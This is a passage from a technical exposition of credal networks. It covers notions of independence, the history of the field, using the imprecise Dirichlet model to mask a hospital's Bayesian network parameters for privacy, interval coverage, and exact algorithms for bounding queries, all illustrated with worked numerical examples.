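A missing arrow stands for independence, which can be defined in two ways. Two variables are independent if their joint probabilities are the products of their separate probabilities, or if learning the value of one does not change the distribution of the other. These definitions agree for a single distribution as long as no probability is zero, but they lead to different concepts for sets of distributions.

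Complete independence requires the product rule to hold for every distribution in the set. Every distribution in the complete extension satisfies this rule, but an average of them can violate it. In Cozman and Mauá's network, nothing connects X to Z, so they are independent in each of the eight joint distributions. An equal-weight average of the distribution built from the lower end of every interval and the one built from the upper ends gives P(Z = 1) = 0.74 but P(Z = 1 | X = 1) = 0.79. X is informative about Z in this average because the distribution with the higher probability of X = 1 also has the higher probability of Z = 1.

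Strong independence requires the product rule only at the corners. It is the usual choice for credal networks, and the strong extension is the largest joint set that satisfies it at every missing arrow. Rocchi and colleagues write that every distribution in the strong extension factorises along the graph, but some averages of the products do not. The averages do not affect the bounds on a query, so complete and strong independence always give the same answers.

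Epistemic irrelevance starts from the second definition. One variable is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning its value leaves the other's credal set unchanged. Suppose the hospital's ill patients also took a second test, with the same interval of 0.844 to 0.906 for a positive result. Under epistemic irrelevance, the probability that the second test is positive could be 0.906 for ill patients who passed the first test and 0.844 for those who failed it. Both values are in the interval, so learning the first result leaves the user's interval for the second test unchanged, even though the actual probability depends on that result. Strong independence does not allow this distribution as a corner of the joint credal set.

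The choice between strong independence and epistemic irrelevance can change the bounds. Mauá and colleagues take two yes/no variables, each with a probability of "yes" between 0.4 and 0.5, and find the lowest probability that their values match. It is 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11, or about 0.455, under epistemic irrelevance. The distribution that gives 5/11 assigns probability 2/11 to "yes, yes" and 3/11 to each of the other three outcomes. Under this distribution, the probability that the first variable is "yes" is 0.4 if the second is "yes" and 0.5 if it is "no", both within the permitted interval.

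In another of their examples, with four variables, the lower bound on a conditional probability is 4/7 (0.571) under strong independence but 13/28 (0.464) under epistemic irrelevance. A user who wants to know whether the event is more likely than not would get a yes under strong independence but no answer under epistemic irrelevance.

Couso, Moral and Walley (1999) compare more of these concepts in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, using two urns of ten balls each. The first urn has 5 red balls, 2 white ones and 3 of unknown colour. The second has 3 red, 3 white and 4 of unknown colour. Someone draws one ball from each urn, and the question is how likely the two balls are to have the same colour.

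| Assumption about the draws | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known about how they are related | 0 | 1 |
| Independent draws, but someone paints the unknown balls afterwards and may coordinate the colours | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| First colour epistemically irrelevant to the second | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Each colour epistemically irrelevant to the other | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Strong independence | 0.38 | 0.62 |
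| Independent draws, and all seven unknown balls have the same colour | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The contents of the urns are equally uncertain in the first five rows, yet the interval shrinks from the whole range to a quarter of it. In the last row, we also know of a link between the two urns, which narrows the interval further. Strong independence is appropriate only when we know of no such link.

The table has separate rows for irrelevance in one direction and in both because epistemic irrelevance, unlike ordinary independence, can be one-sided. Suppose the colour of the first ball decides which of two urns the second ball comes from, and each urn has 3 red balls, 3 white balls and 4 of unknown colour. Learning the first ball's colour leaves the probability that the second is red between 0.3 and 0.7. But learning that the second ball is red widens the interval for the probability that the first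 is red from 0.5–0.8 to 0.30–0.90.

Couso, Moral and Walley disagree about which independence concept to use when no random mechanism, such as a draw from an urn, justifies the product rule. Walley prefers the epistemic concepts because they have a direct meaning in terms of the bets a person would accept. Couso and Moral think strong independence is suitable whenever the two outcomes have causally unrelated origins.

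Strong independence also has practical advantages. In a Bayesian network with the chain W → X → Y → Z, W does not help predict Z once X is known. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2013) constructs a joint set that satisfies epistemic independence at each step of the chain but lacks this property. The strong extension preserves every independence the graph implies, provided that all combinations of values have positive probability. It is also much simpler to describe. With an interval for every probability, the chain's strong extension has 128 corners, compared with more than 6 million for the largest set that epistemic independence allows.

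The choice makes no difference for the hospital's two-node network. An arrow joins its only two variables, so there is no independence assumption to interpret.

### Experts, scarce data and the estimate of 1951

Credal networks were originally developed for reasons unrelated to privacy. Bayesian networks appeared in the mid-1980s, and their builders soon struggled to get all the probabilities they needed. Experts often could not give an exact number for every row of every table, and data were often too scarce or unreliable to supply one. Mauá and Cozman add that researchers also wanted to test how sensitive a network's conclusions were to small changes in its numbers, and to have a common framework for several rival ways of representing uncertainty.

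Mauá and Cozman's standard example is a US intelligence estimate from March 1951 that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". They translate this into a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. They also draw the reasoning behind the estimate as a graph, in which a coup or the assassination of the Yugoslav leader Tito could change the regime, which could affect the decision to invade.

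The numbers come from the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, considerably higher than the official had assumed. He then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. Each member had a fairly definite number in mind. They had never agreed on an interval, and had all approved the same words without noticing that their numbers differed. A credal set can represent both disagreement between experts and experts who cannot name a number, but this example better illustrates the first.

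Mauá and Cozman trace the first Bayesian networks with sets in their tables to a 1990 paper by María Teresa Lamata and Serafín Moral on graphs with upper and lower probabilities. In 1993, José Cano, Miguel Delgado and Moral published an axiomatic framework for passing uncertain information through a directed graph, and Mauá and Cozman consider this line of work the most representative of the period. Early researchers took the strong extension for granted. Later in the decade, largely under Walley's influence, they accepted that a graph could have several meanings, depending on the concept of independence used.

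The terminology also took time to settle. The philosopher Isaac Levi had introduced the term "credal set", and Marco Zaffalon proposed "credal network" for what Cozman had been calling a quasi-Bayesian network. *Credal networks* (Cozman, 2000) then presented a full theory of the models under the new name. Most later work concerned algorithms. Applications now range from engineering to medical diagnosis, according to *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021).

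### Hiding a number that exists

Rocchi and colleagues propose using the same mathematics for a different purpose. Traditional applications use an interval because nobody has a single number that everyone should accept. Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, argued that a person can refuse to name a probability out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not justify one. The hospital, by contrast, has counted its patients and knows that the training estimate is exactly 0.15. It publishes the interval 0.149 to 0.158 to keep others from learning that number. This masking changes how a user should interpret the network.

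Strong independence is easier to justify for a masked network. Cozman's main objection to the concept is that it has no direct justification unless one assumes that the set contains a single correct distribution with ordinary independence. A masked network meets this assumption because the hospital's unprotected network is a Bayesian network on the published graph, and its parameters lie in the published intervals. A user who wants the unprotected network's result for a query can therefore rely on the strong extension and has no reason to use the wider sets that epistemic irrelevance allows.

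Masking also limits what the intervals guarantee. An interval used because data are scarce is meant to express uncertainty about the population, whereas one used to hide a training estimate only has to contain that estimate. If 12% of the population has the disease, the hospital's interval of 0.149 to 0.158 contains the training estimate but not the population probability.

A masked network also depends on secrecy, unlike an expert's interval. Kent's colleagues could have explained how they arrived at 0.2 to 0.8 without making the range less useful. But anyone who knows that the hospital used the imprecise Dirichlet model with S = 2 can recover the training estimate of about 0.15 from the bounds 0.149 and 0.158.

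## How the intervals are built and which probabilities they enclose

The bounds 0.149 and 0.158 come from the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996. He designed it to make predictions from a few observations when one knows nothing else. In his example, someone draws six marbles from a closed bag of coloured marbles, gets blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and wants to know the probability of red on a later draw.

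### From one prior to a set of priors

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over the unknown proportions of the colours and updates it with the draws. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution. For k colours with proportions θ₁, …, θₖ, its density is proportional to

θ₁^(St₁ − 1) × … × θₖ^(Stₖ − 1)

The numbers t₁, …, tₖ are positive and add up to 1. Each tᵢ is a prior guess at the proportion of colour i, and S is the weight of the guess. If nᵢ of N draws have colour i, Bayes' rule adds nᵢ to the exponent of θᵢ. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, in which the expected proportion of colour i is

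(nᵢ + S tᵢ) / (N + S)

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency nᵢ/N, with weight N, and the guess tᵢ, with weight S, so the guess counts as much as S extra observations.

The guess is hard to choose. Laplace's prior adds one observation of every colour. If the colours are "red" and "not red", it gives red a probability of 2/8, or 0.25. If they are red, blue and green, the probability is 2/9, and with ten possible colours it is 2/16. Nobody has looked into the bag, so the number of colours is arbitrary. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, also notes that with two colours and equal guesses, the probability of red is 1/2 both before any draws and after 100 draws of each colour, although by then we know far more about the bag.

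Walley's solution was to fix S and use all possible guesses at once. Bayes' rule updates every prior in the set, and as tᵢ runs from 0 to 1, the expected proportion runs from

nᵢ / (N + S) to (nᵢ + S) / (N + S)

Before any draws, this is the vacuous interval from 0 to 1. After the six marbles, with S = 1, the probability of red is between 1/7 and 2/7, however many colours there are. After 100 draws of each of two colours, with S = 2, it is between 0.495 and 0.505. (The two ends are limits, because a guess of exactly 0 or 1 does not give a proper prior. Rocchi and colleagues call the formula a maximum a posteriori estimate, which would be the peak of the posterior distribution, but it is the mean.)

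### One interval for each row

Rocchi and colleagues apply the model locally, meaning separately to each row of each probability table. N is the number of records with that row's combination of parent values, so for the test in ill patients N is 30, not 200. With S = 10, the hospital's network looks like this.

| | N | Training estimate | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(disease) | 200 | 0.150 | 0.143 to 0.190 | 0.048 |
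| P(positive \| disease) | 30 | 0.900 | 0.675 to 0.925 | 0.250 |
| P(positive \| healthy) | 170 | 0.100 | 0.094 to 0.150 | 0.056 |

We can think of S as ten imaginary patients added to each row. If all ten imaginary ill patients test negative, 27 of 40 are positive, the lower end of the second interval. If all ten test positive, 37 of 40 are, the upper end. *Unifying parameter learning and modelling complex systems with epistemic uncertainty* (Baudrit, Destercke and Wuillemin, 2016) similarly interprets the parameter as the number of "unseen" data.

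The hospital could also apply the model once, to all four cells of its original table, and divide the ten imaginary patients among them. If all ten were ill and tested positive, P(positive | disease) would be 0.925, but P(positive | healthy) would be exactly 0.1 because no imaginary patients would be left to change it. Each entry would still have the same interval as in the table above because, as Bernard explains, every branch of a tree of categories inherits the same S. But a user could no longer choose the entries independently. Local use gives each row its own ten patients, so the credal sets are separately specified and allow more joint distributions.

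The width of an interval is S/(N + S), which depends on the number of records and not on what they contain. Bernard interprets S as the number of observations needed to halve the initial width of 1. With S = 10, the intervals in a row with 10 patients have a width of 0.5, and those in a row with no patients span all of [0, 1] (the vacuous interval).

Suppose the test result also depended on whether the patient takes a certain drug. If only three of the ill patients take it, and two of them tested positive, the interval is 2/13 to 12/13, or 0.154 to 0.923. This excludes very little, even though the hospital has records of 200 patients. Large networks can have many such rows. A variable with four parents that have three values each needs 81 rows, so 1,250 records leave an average of 15 per row. The interval for a row with 15 records is 0.4 wide at S = 10 and 0.87 wide at S = 100.

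The wide intervals at least warn users that these rows rest on little data, which the single probabilities of a noisy network do not.

### Why the training estimate is always inside

Take any row with at least one record, and suppose n of its N records have the value in question. The lower end, n/(N + S), cannot be above n/N, because it has the same numerator and a larger denominator. The upper end can be written as

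(n + S) / (N + S) = [N × (n/N) + S × 1] / (N + S)

The upper bound is a weighted average of n/N and 1, so it cannot be below n/N. The interval therefore contains the training estimate for every S and every dataset. The proof does not require the patients to be typical of any population or the records to be accurate. Because it holds for every row, the hospital's unprotected network is always one of the networks the intervals allow.

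The training estimate is usually off-center in the interval. Its distance from the lower end is n/N times the width, so an estimate of 0.9 lies nine tenths of the way up. A user who took the midpoint of 0.675 and 0.925 as a best guess would think the test detects 80% of ill patients instead of 90%.

Containment also depends on the prior guesses covering the whole range from 0 to 1. Baudrit and colleagues designed their method for combining data with other information, such as expert opinion. Each source supplies an interval and a weight, and the published bounds are weighted averages of the sources' bounds. Suppose an expert believed that the test detects 50% to 60% of ill patients, and the hospital gave this opinion a weight of 30, the same as its 30 ill patients. With a weight of 2 for the vacuous prior, the bounds would be

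(0 + 30 × 0.5 + 27) / 62 = 0.677 and (2 + 30 × 0.6 + 27) / 62 = 0.758

The training estimate of 0.9 lies outside the interval. The interval could still be a reasonable estimate of the detection rate if the expert is good, but a hospital that released it could not promise that it contains the training estimate.

### Contamination gives the same sets

Rocchi and colleagues describe a second way to build the intervals. Contamination starts from a finished probability distribution p, which may come from data or from an expert. For a chosen η between 0 and 1, the credal set contains every distribution r with

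r(x) ≥ (1 − η) × p(x) for every value x

These lower limits add up to 1 − η, so a share η of the probability is left to distribute freely. Every r in the set can therefore be written as (1 − η)p + ηq, where q can be any distribution. The probability of x ranges from (1 − η)p(x) to (1 − η)p(x) + η.

The imprecise Dirichlet model has the same form. Its expected proportion can be rewritten as

(nᵢ + S tᵢ) / (N + S) = N/(N + S) × nᵢ/N + S/(N + S) × tᵢ

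This is the training estimate nᵢ/N contaminated with η = S/(N + S), with the guess t in place of q. If t ranges over all distributions, the two credal sets are identical. At S = 10, the three rows of the example have η = 0.048, 0.25 and 0.056, which are also the widths of their intervals. Denœux (2006), in *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions*, splits the model in the same way. Each value gets its observed frequency multiplied by N/(N + S), and the remaining S/(N + S) is not assigned to any particular value.

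The equivalence holds for variables with more than two values as well. Suppose the test could also be unclear, and the 30 ill patients had 24 positive, 3 unclear and 3 negative results. At S = 10, the credal set has three corners, one for each result that all ten imaginary patients might have:

- (0.850, 0.075, 0.075)
- (0.600, 0.325, 0.075)
- (0.600, 0.075, 0.325)

A hospital that publishes only the interval for each result loses no information about the set of probabilities here. The lower limits define the whole set, and the upper limits follow from them because the probabilities must add up to 1. In Cozman and Mauá's polygon, by contrast, the intervals described a larger set than the original.

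The two methods differ only when the hospital uses one setting for the whole network. A single S makes the intervals wider in rows with fewer records, whereas a single η gives all rows the same width. At η = 0.05, the example's intervals would be 0.143 to 0.193, 0.855 to 0.905 and 0.095 to 0.145. The row with 30 patients, or even one with three, would look as precise as the row with 200.

Rocchi and colleagues left contamination out of their experiments because an attacker can recover the original probabilities from the published sets. This concern also applies to the imprecise Dirichlet model, which produces the same sets row by row.

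### The population probability can lie outside

According to Rocchi and colleagues, the intervals "enclose the point estimates of the ground-truth BN parameters". The ground truth here is the hidden Bayesian network (BN), whose parameters are estimated from the training data. A reader could mistake it for the population, because later in the paper "ground truth" means the network that generated the artificial population for the experiments.

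The population probability can lie outside the interval because the interval shrinks faster than the sampling error. An estimate from N records has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the population probability. The interval's width is S/(N + S), which is roughly S/N once N is much larger than S. If the hospital collects four times as many records, the standard error halves, while the interval shrinks to about a quarter of its width.

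Even in the hospital's small sample, the interval for P(positive | disease) at S = 1 is much narrower than the range in which the population probability could easily lie. It runs from 0.871 to 0.903, a width of 0.032, while the standard error is 0.055.

Suppose the test detects exactly 90% of ill people in the population, and many hospitals each draw a random sample of ill patients. The table gives the share of hospitals whose interval would contain 0.9.

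| Ill patients in the sample | Standard error | Width at S = 1 | Contains 0.9 | Width at S = 10 | Contains 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.055 | 0.032 | 24% | 0.250 | 82% |
| 300 | 0.017 | 0.0033 | 8% | 0.032 | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | 2% | 0.0033 | 26% |

The more patients a hospital has, the more likely it is to publish an interval that misses the population probability. To prevent this, S would have to grow at least in proportion to √N.

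Walley's model can do better than this, because it provides a posterior distribution for every prior in the set. The published interval covers only the means of those distributions, not their spread. In *Robust Estimators under the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Hutter derives credible intervals, which account for the spread, as well as the robust intervals that come from varying the prior. For P(positive | disease) at S = 2, the means range from 0.844 to 0.906, while the lowest 2.5% point and the highest 97.5% point across all the posterior distributions are 0.70 and 0.98. A user would need the wider interval to draw conclusions about the population.

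### How large S should be

Walley suggested S = 1 or S = 2 for statistical use, and Bernard's lectures explain why. If S is close to 0, the intervals are too narrow, and a single red draw is enough to give red a probability of almost 1. If S is very large, the intervals stay close to vacuous even after data are observed. S should be just large enough for the intervals to include the answers that other reasonable methods give.

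For a yes/no variable, two standard Bayesian priors fit within this range. Jeffreys' prior adds half an observation to each value, which requires S = 1, and Laplace's prior adds one observation to each, which requires S = 2.

A more surprising argument for S = 1 comes from frequentist statistics. Suppose ten trials give eight successes and two failures, and we want to test whether the chance of success is at most one half. The p-value depends on whether the experimenter had planned to stop after ten trials, after eight successes or after two failures, and on whether the observed result counts among the "more extreme" ones. The possible p-values range from 0.011 to 0.055, on both sides of the usual threshold of 0.05. With S = 1, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives exactly these two numbers as the lower and upper probabilities that the chance of success is at most one half. Denœux also notes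 that, for yes/no data, Dempster's theory of belief functions leads to the same predictions as S = 1, although it starts from different principles.

The arguments are weaker when there are many possible values. Laplace's prior would then require S to equal the number of values, which brings back the dependence on how we divide up the categories. Bernard favoured S = 2 in these cases but considered the question unsettled.

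*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) criticises S = 2 for learning too fast when a count is zero, and proposes using a range of values for S. In the hospital's data, if all 30 ill patients had tested positive, the interval at S = 2 would put the share of missed cases at no more than 2/32, or about 6%. But a test that misses 9% of ill people would still detect all 30 in about 6% of samples, so ruling out 9% would be rash.

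A hospital can't use any of these arguments to choose the size of S when the purpose is to hide the training estimates. S then depends on how much the hospital wants to conceal, and it can reasonably be much larger. Rocchi and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

| | S = 1 | S = 10 | S = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(disease) | 0.149 to 0.154 | 0.143 to 0.190 | 0.100 to 0.433 |
| P(positive \| disease) | 0.871 to 0.903 | 0.675 to 0.925 | 0.208 to 0.977 |
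| P(positive \| healthy) | 0.099 to 0.105 | 0.094 to 0.150 | 0.063 to 0.433 |

S = 100 would be hard to defend as a statement of prior ignorance, because it gives the imaginary ill patients more than three times the weight of the real ones. It is legitimate as a mask, but it makes the last two intervals in the right-hand column overlap, so a user can't tell whether ill patients are more likely to test positive than healthy ones.

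The interval for a larger S always contains the interval for a smaller one. A hospital can therefore widen its intervals as much as it likes, and they will still contain the training estimate. It can also choose S separately for each variable, which Rocchi and colleagues suggest as an additional protection.

### Intervals built to cover the population

A hospital that wants its intervals to describe the population can build them to meet two requirements set by Denœux. The bounds must hold in at least a chosen share of samples, such as 95%, and they must approach the population probabilities as the sample grows. Denœux considers it too strict to require bounds that are certain to hold for the population. Someone who has drawn a red marble knows that the proportion of red is not zero, but it could still be arbitrarily small, so only vacuous bounds would be certain to hold.

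To achieve this he uses confidence intervals. One formula he cites, from Quesenberry and Hurst, has the endpoints

[a + 2n ± √(a(a + 4n(N − n)/N))] / (2(N + a))

where a is 3.84 for 95% confidence. The coverage is approximate and improves with larger samples.

| | Training estimate | Imprecise Dirichlet model, S = 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(disease) | 0.150 | 0.143 to 0.190 | 0.107 to 0.206 |
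| P(positive \| disease) | 0.900 | 0.675 to 0.925 | 0.744 to 0.965 |
| P(positive \| healthy) | 0.100 | 0.094 to 0.150 | 0.063 to 0.154 |

If 12% of the population has the disease, the confidence interval contains the population probability but the interval at S = 10 does not. In the second row, the confidence interval is narrower but has a higher upper bound. The imprecise Dirichlet interval in that row extends only 0.025 above the training estimate, less than half a standard error. With 20,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval for P(disease) at S = 10 would be 0.1499 to 0.1504. The 95% confidence interval would be 0.145 to 0.155, about 20 times as wide.

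These confidence intervals always contain the training estimate too. A hospital that published them could therefore guarantee that they contain the hidden network's parameters, and could also state that each contains the population probability with about 95% probability.

The second promise is harder to keep in larger networks. If the three intervals in the table miss independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is about 86%. For the ten-variable network with 63 intervals, it is about 4%. Most queries combine several intervals, so a user needs those intervals to be right at the same time.

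Goodman's version of the formula deals with the same problem for a single variable with K values by dividing the permitted 5% error by K, which raises a. The hospital can apply the same correction to a network by dividing by the number of intervals instead. With the three intervals of the example, a rises to 5.73 and the interval for P(positive | disease) widens to [0.700, 0.972]. In a network with 63 intervals, the interval for the same row would be about [0.60, 0.98].

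Confidence intervals also assume that the patients are a random sample of the population. If doctors send mainly severe cases to this hospital, and the test detects severe cases more easily, the interval may miss the population's detection rate no matter how many patients the hospital records.

### The graph is assumed correct

Both kinds of interval allow for uncertainty in the tables but not in the graph. Rocchi and colleagues assume that the hospital already knows the graph, as do Baudrit and colleagues. This does no harm in the two-node network, which makes no independence assumption, but adding a third variable can introduce one that is false.

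Suppose the 30 ill patients took a second test, which also found 27 of them positive, and the graph has arrows from the disease to each test but none between the tests. The graph then makes the two results independent in ill patients, so the hidden network gives a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 that both tests miss the disease. At S = 2, the intervals give bounds of 0.009 and 0.024. But if both tests missed the same three patients, the actual frequency in the hospital's data is 3/30, or 0.1. The bounds contain the hidden network's probability, as guaranteed, but that probability is too low by a factor of ten even for the patients used to build the network. More patients in the same proportions would only narrow the bounds around 0.01.

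## Computing exact bounds on a query

The hospital's credal network has an interval for each probability in its tables. Users usually want a different probability, such as how likely a patient with a positive test is to be ill. The exact bounds on such a query are its smallest and largest values over the strong extension.

The bounds come with a conditional guarantee. If a Bayesian network has the published graph, and every distribution in its tables lies in the corresponding local credal set, then its answer to any query lies within the exact bounds. The proof takes two lines:

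1. The network's joint distribution is a product of one distribution from each local credal set, so it belongs to the strong extension.
2. The bounds are the smallest and largest answers in the strong extension, so the network's answer cannot lie outside them.

The hospital's hidden network always meets both conditions, because its graph is the published one and the intervals contain every training estimate. Rocchi and colleagues write that credal networks ensure correct responses to queries even when the bounds are broad. This is true if "correct" means that the response includes the hidden network's answer, and if the bounds are exact or outer, since inner bounds can exclude that answer.

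### A query as a ratio

Write d for P(disease), a for P(positive | disease) and b for P(positive | healthy). The query is then

P(disease | positive) = d × a / (d × a + (1 − d) × b)

Every query on a network has this form. The numerator adds up the joint probabilities of all the cases that fit both the query and the evidence, and the denominator adds up those that fit the evidence. Each joint probability is a product of table entries. Mauá and Cozman prove that a user can find the exact bounds by optimising this ratio over the products alone. An average of two joint distributions P₁ and P₂ gives the answer

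w × P₁(query | evidence) + (1 − w) × P₂(query | evidence)

where the weight w depends on how probable each distribution makes the evidence. The result lies between the two separate answers, so averaging can never produce a new minimum or maximum.

The numerator and the denominator are both multilinear, which means that each is a linear function of any one parameter if the others stay fixed. Changing a single parameter t therefore changes the answer as

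(p + q × t) / (r + s × t)

for some constants p, q, r and s. The slope of this function has the same sign as q × r − p × s, which does not contain t. As long as the denominator stays positive, the answer either never falls or never rises as t increases, so one end of the interval is at least as good as any value inside it.

Starting from any network that the intervals allow, we can move one parameter at a time to whichever end of its interval gives the higher answer. The answer never decreases, and the process stops at a network that uses only end points, so the upper bound occurs at a combination of end points. The lower bound does too, since we can instead choose the end that gives the lower answer each time. For variables with three or more values, the same argument leads to a corner of each local credal set.

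### The example at three widths

In the running example, a user can find the right combination without searching. Dividing the probability of disease by the probability of health gives the odds

d/(1 − d) × a/b

which rise with d and a and fall with b, whatever the other values are. The lower bound therefore uses the lowest d, the lowest a and the highest b, and the upper bound uses the opposite ends.

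| | P(disease) | P(positive \| disease) | P(positive \| healthy) | P(disease \| positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1, lower bound | 0.149 (low) | 0.871 (low) | 0.105 (high) | 0.592 |
| S = 1, upper bound | 0.154 (high) | 0.903 (high) | 0.099 (low) | 0.624 |
| S = 10, lower bound | 0.143 (low) | 0.675 (low) | 0.150 (high) | 0.429 |
| S = 10, upper bound | 0.190 (high) | 0.925 (high) | 0.094 (low) | 0.697 |
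| S = 100, lower bound | 0.100 (low) | 0.208 (low) | 0.433 (high) | 0.051 |
| S = 100, upper bound | 0.433 (high) | 0.977 (high) | 0.063 (low) | 0.922 |

For the lower bound at S = 10, "ill and positive" has probability 0.143 × 0.675 = 0.096 and "healthy and positive" has 0.857 × 0.150 = 0.129, so the bound is 0.096/0.225 = 0.429. It is reached when the ten imaginary patients added to the disease row are all healthy, the ten added ill patients all test negative, and the ten added healthy patients all test positive.

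All three intervals contain the hidden network's answer of 0.614. The noisy network's answer, 0.391, lies outside the first two.

Other queries need different end points. The lower bound on P(positive) at S = 10 is 0.177 and uses the lowest value of b, while the lower bound on P(disease | positive) uses the highest. No pair of networks that a hospital could publish would give the bounds on every query, so a user has to repeat the optimisation for each query.

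Dividing the bounds on "ill and positive" (0.096 to 0.176) by the bounds on "positive" (0.177 to 0.298) gives 0.32 to 0.99, far wider than the exact 0.429 to 0.697. Each endpoint combines a numerator and a denominator from different networks. For example, the 0.99 uses the highest P(disease) in the numerator and the lowest in the denominator.

The guarantee covers the population only if the population also meets the guarantee's two conditions. Suppose the registry figures from the tracing attack are the true population probabilities: 0.12 for the disease, 0.85 for a positive test in ill people and 0.12 for a positive test in healthy people. A person with a positive test then has the disease with probability 0.491. This is outside the bounds at S = 1. It is inside the bounds at S = 10, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this, because 0.12 is outside the hospital's interval for P(disease). An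 error in one parameter may or may not push the answer out of bounds.

The bounds can be informative even if one parameter is completely unknown. Cozman and Mauá use the three prisoners puzzle, in which the king condemns each prisoner independently with probability 1/2. Exactly one will be executed, and a guard who knows which one tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 will go free. If prisoner 1 will die, the guard could have named prisoner 2 or prisoner 3. Let g be the probability that he names prisoner 2 in that case. The probability that prisoner 1 dies is then g/(1 + g), which is 1/3 if the guard picks at random. If g can be anything from 0 to 1, the bounds are 0 and 1/2. If the king's probabilities are also uncertain, between 19/40 and 21/40, the upper bound rises only to 441/802, or about 0.55.

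### Searching the combinations

The most direct exact method lists every combination of corners, runs ordinary Bayesian network inference on each, and keeps the smallest and largest answers. For the running example at S = 10, the eight combinations give these answers.

| P(positive \| disease) | P(positive \| healthy) | P(disease) = 0.143 | P(disease) = 0.190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.675 | 0.150 | 0.429 | 0.514 |
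| 0.675 | 0.094 | 0.544 | 0.627 |
| 0.925 | 0.150 | 0.507 | 0.592 |
| 0.925 | 0.094 | 0.620 | 0.697 |

Enumeration is impossible for larger networks, such as the ten-variable one with about 9 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

An exact method has to rule out every better combination of parameter values, and improving one parameter at a time can miss some, because the best value for one parameter can depend on the others. Suppose two independent yes/no variables each have a probability of "yes" between 0.3 and 0.6, and we want the highest probability that their values match. With both at 0.6, it is 0.52. Lowering either one to 0.3 reduces it to 0.46, but lowering both to 0.3 raises it to 0.58.

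It helps to shrink the network first. Cozman and Mauá list four steps:

- Remove variables that are neither part of the query or evidence nor ancestors of a variable that is.
- Merge all the values of an observed variable that did not occur into one.
- Drop the arrows that leave observed variables, since their values are now known.
- Remove everything that no longer has a connection to the query.

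Their example has six variables, with evidence on three, and these steps leave four. If all six were yes/no variables with an interval in every row, the number of combinations would fall from 8,192 to 128.

Branch and bound can then discard many combinations at once by dividing them into groups, calculating a quick outer bound for each group, and dropping any group that cannot beat the best answer found so far. Suppose a user looking for the upper bound in the table above has already found 0.697. If a quick calculation shows that no network with P(disease) = 0.143 can exceed 0.65, the user can skip that column.

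*Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* describes what its authors believed to be the first search of this kind for credal networks to run until it proved its answer optimal. The search starts from the full network and gradually thins out the local credal sets until only ordinary Bayesian networks remain. It usually explored a tiny fraction of the strong extension's potential corners.

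### Turning the query into a program for a solver

Another approach is to write the query as an optimisation problem and give it to general-purpose software. De Campos and Cozman did this in *Inference in credal networks using multilinear programming* (2004) and reported more accurate results in larger networks than earlier algorithms had achieved.

A ratio is awkward for such software, but the Charnes–Cooper transformation removes it by scaling the denominator to 1. In the running example, let k = 1/P(positive). The upper bound is then the solution of this program:

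- Maximise q₁
- subject to q₁ = k × d × a
- q₀ = k × (1 − d) × b
- q₁ + q₀ = 1
- k ≥ 0, with d, a and b in their published intervals.

At S = 10 the solution has k = 3.96, q₁ = 0.697 and q₀ = 0.303. The program still contains the products k × d × a and k × (1 − d) × b, so it is multilinear and much harder to solve than a linear program. If the original numerator and denominator were linear, the program would be linear too, and computers could solve it easily.

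Larger networks have more products, each with more factors. De Campos and Cozman simplify them by summing over the variables one at a time and naming each intermediate result. In an example from *Inference in Credal Networks Through Integer Programming* (de Campos and Cozman, 2007), with six yes/no variables, the original objective has 16 products of six factors each. The simplified version has 22 products, each with at most three factors. The number of products usually falls too, but here it rises.

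Solvers for multilinear programs also use branch and bound. Mauá and Cozman describe these solvers as slow and numerically unstable, but the solvers accept a credal set as a list of constraints, while the other methods need its corners. This advantage matters little to a hospital that uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, because the credal set in each row for a variable with k values has only k corners.

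The 2007 method turns the multilinear program into an integer program, for which better software exists. The optimum always lies at corners, so each row can have one on/off switch per corner, with exactly one switch on. For example, P(disease) becomes 0.143 × u₁ + 0.190 × u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are 0 or 1 and add up to 1.

The program then contains products of a switch u and an unknown r between 0 and 1. De Campos and Cozman replace each product with a new variable y and two linear constraints:

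- 0 ≤ y ≤ u
- r − 1 + u ≤ y ≤ r

If u is 0, the first constraint forces y to be 0, and if u is 1, the second forces y to equal r. In both cases y equals r × u, although the constraints contain no multiplication.

This works only if no product contains two unknown intermediate results, so the algorithm processes parents before children and builds the constraints along the way. Building them takes polynomial time for a polytree, a graph with no loops even when arrow directions are ignored. Polynomial time means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Solving the resulting program can still take exponential time.

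### Carrying sets through the network

Ordinary Bayesian network software often uses variable elimination. To eliminate a variable, it multiplies all the tables that include the variable, adds up the results over the variable's values, and stores the smaller table in their place. After it has eliminated everything except the query, it is left with one number for the cases that fit the query and one for those that don't.

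*A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon, 2011) extends this method to credal networks. Its algorithm carries a set of pairs instead of a single table, and each pair comes from one choice of corners. The first part of a pair eventually gives the probability that the evidence holds and the query event is false ("healthy and positive" in the example). The second part gives the probability that the evidence holds and the query event is true ("ill and positive").

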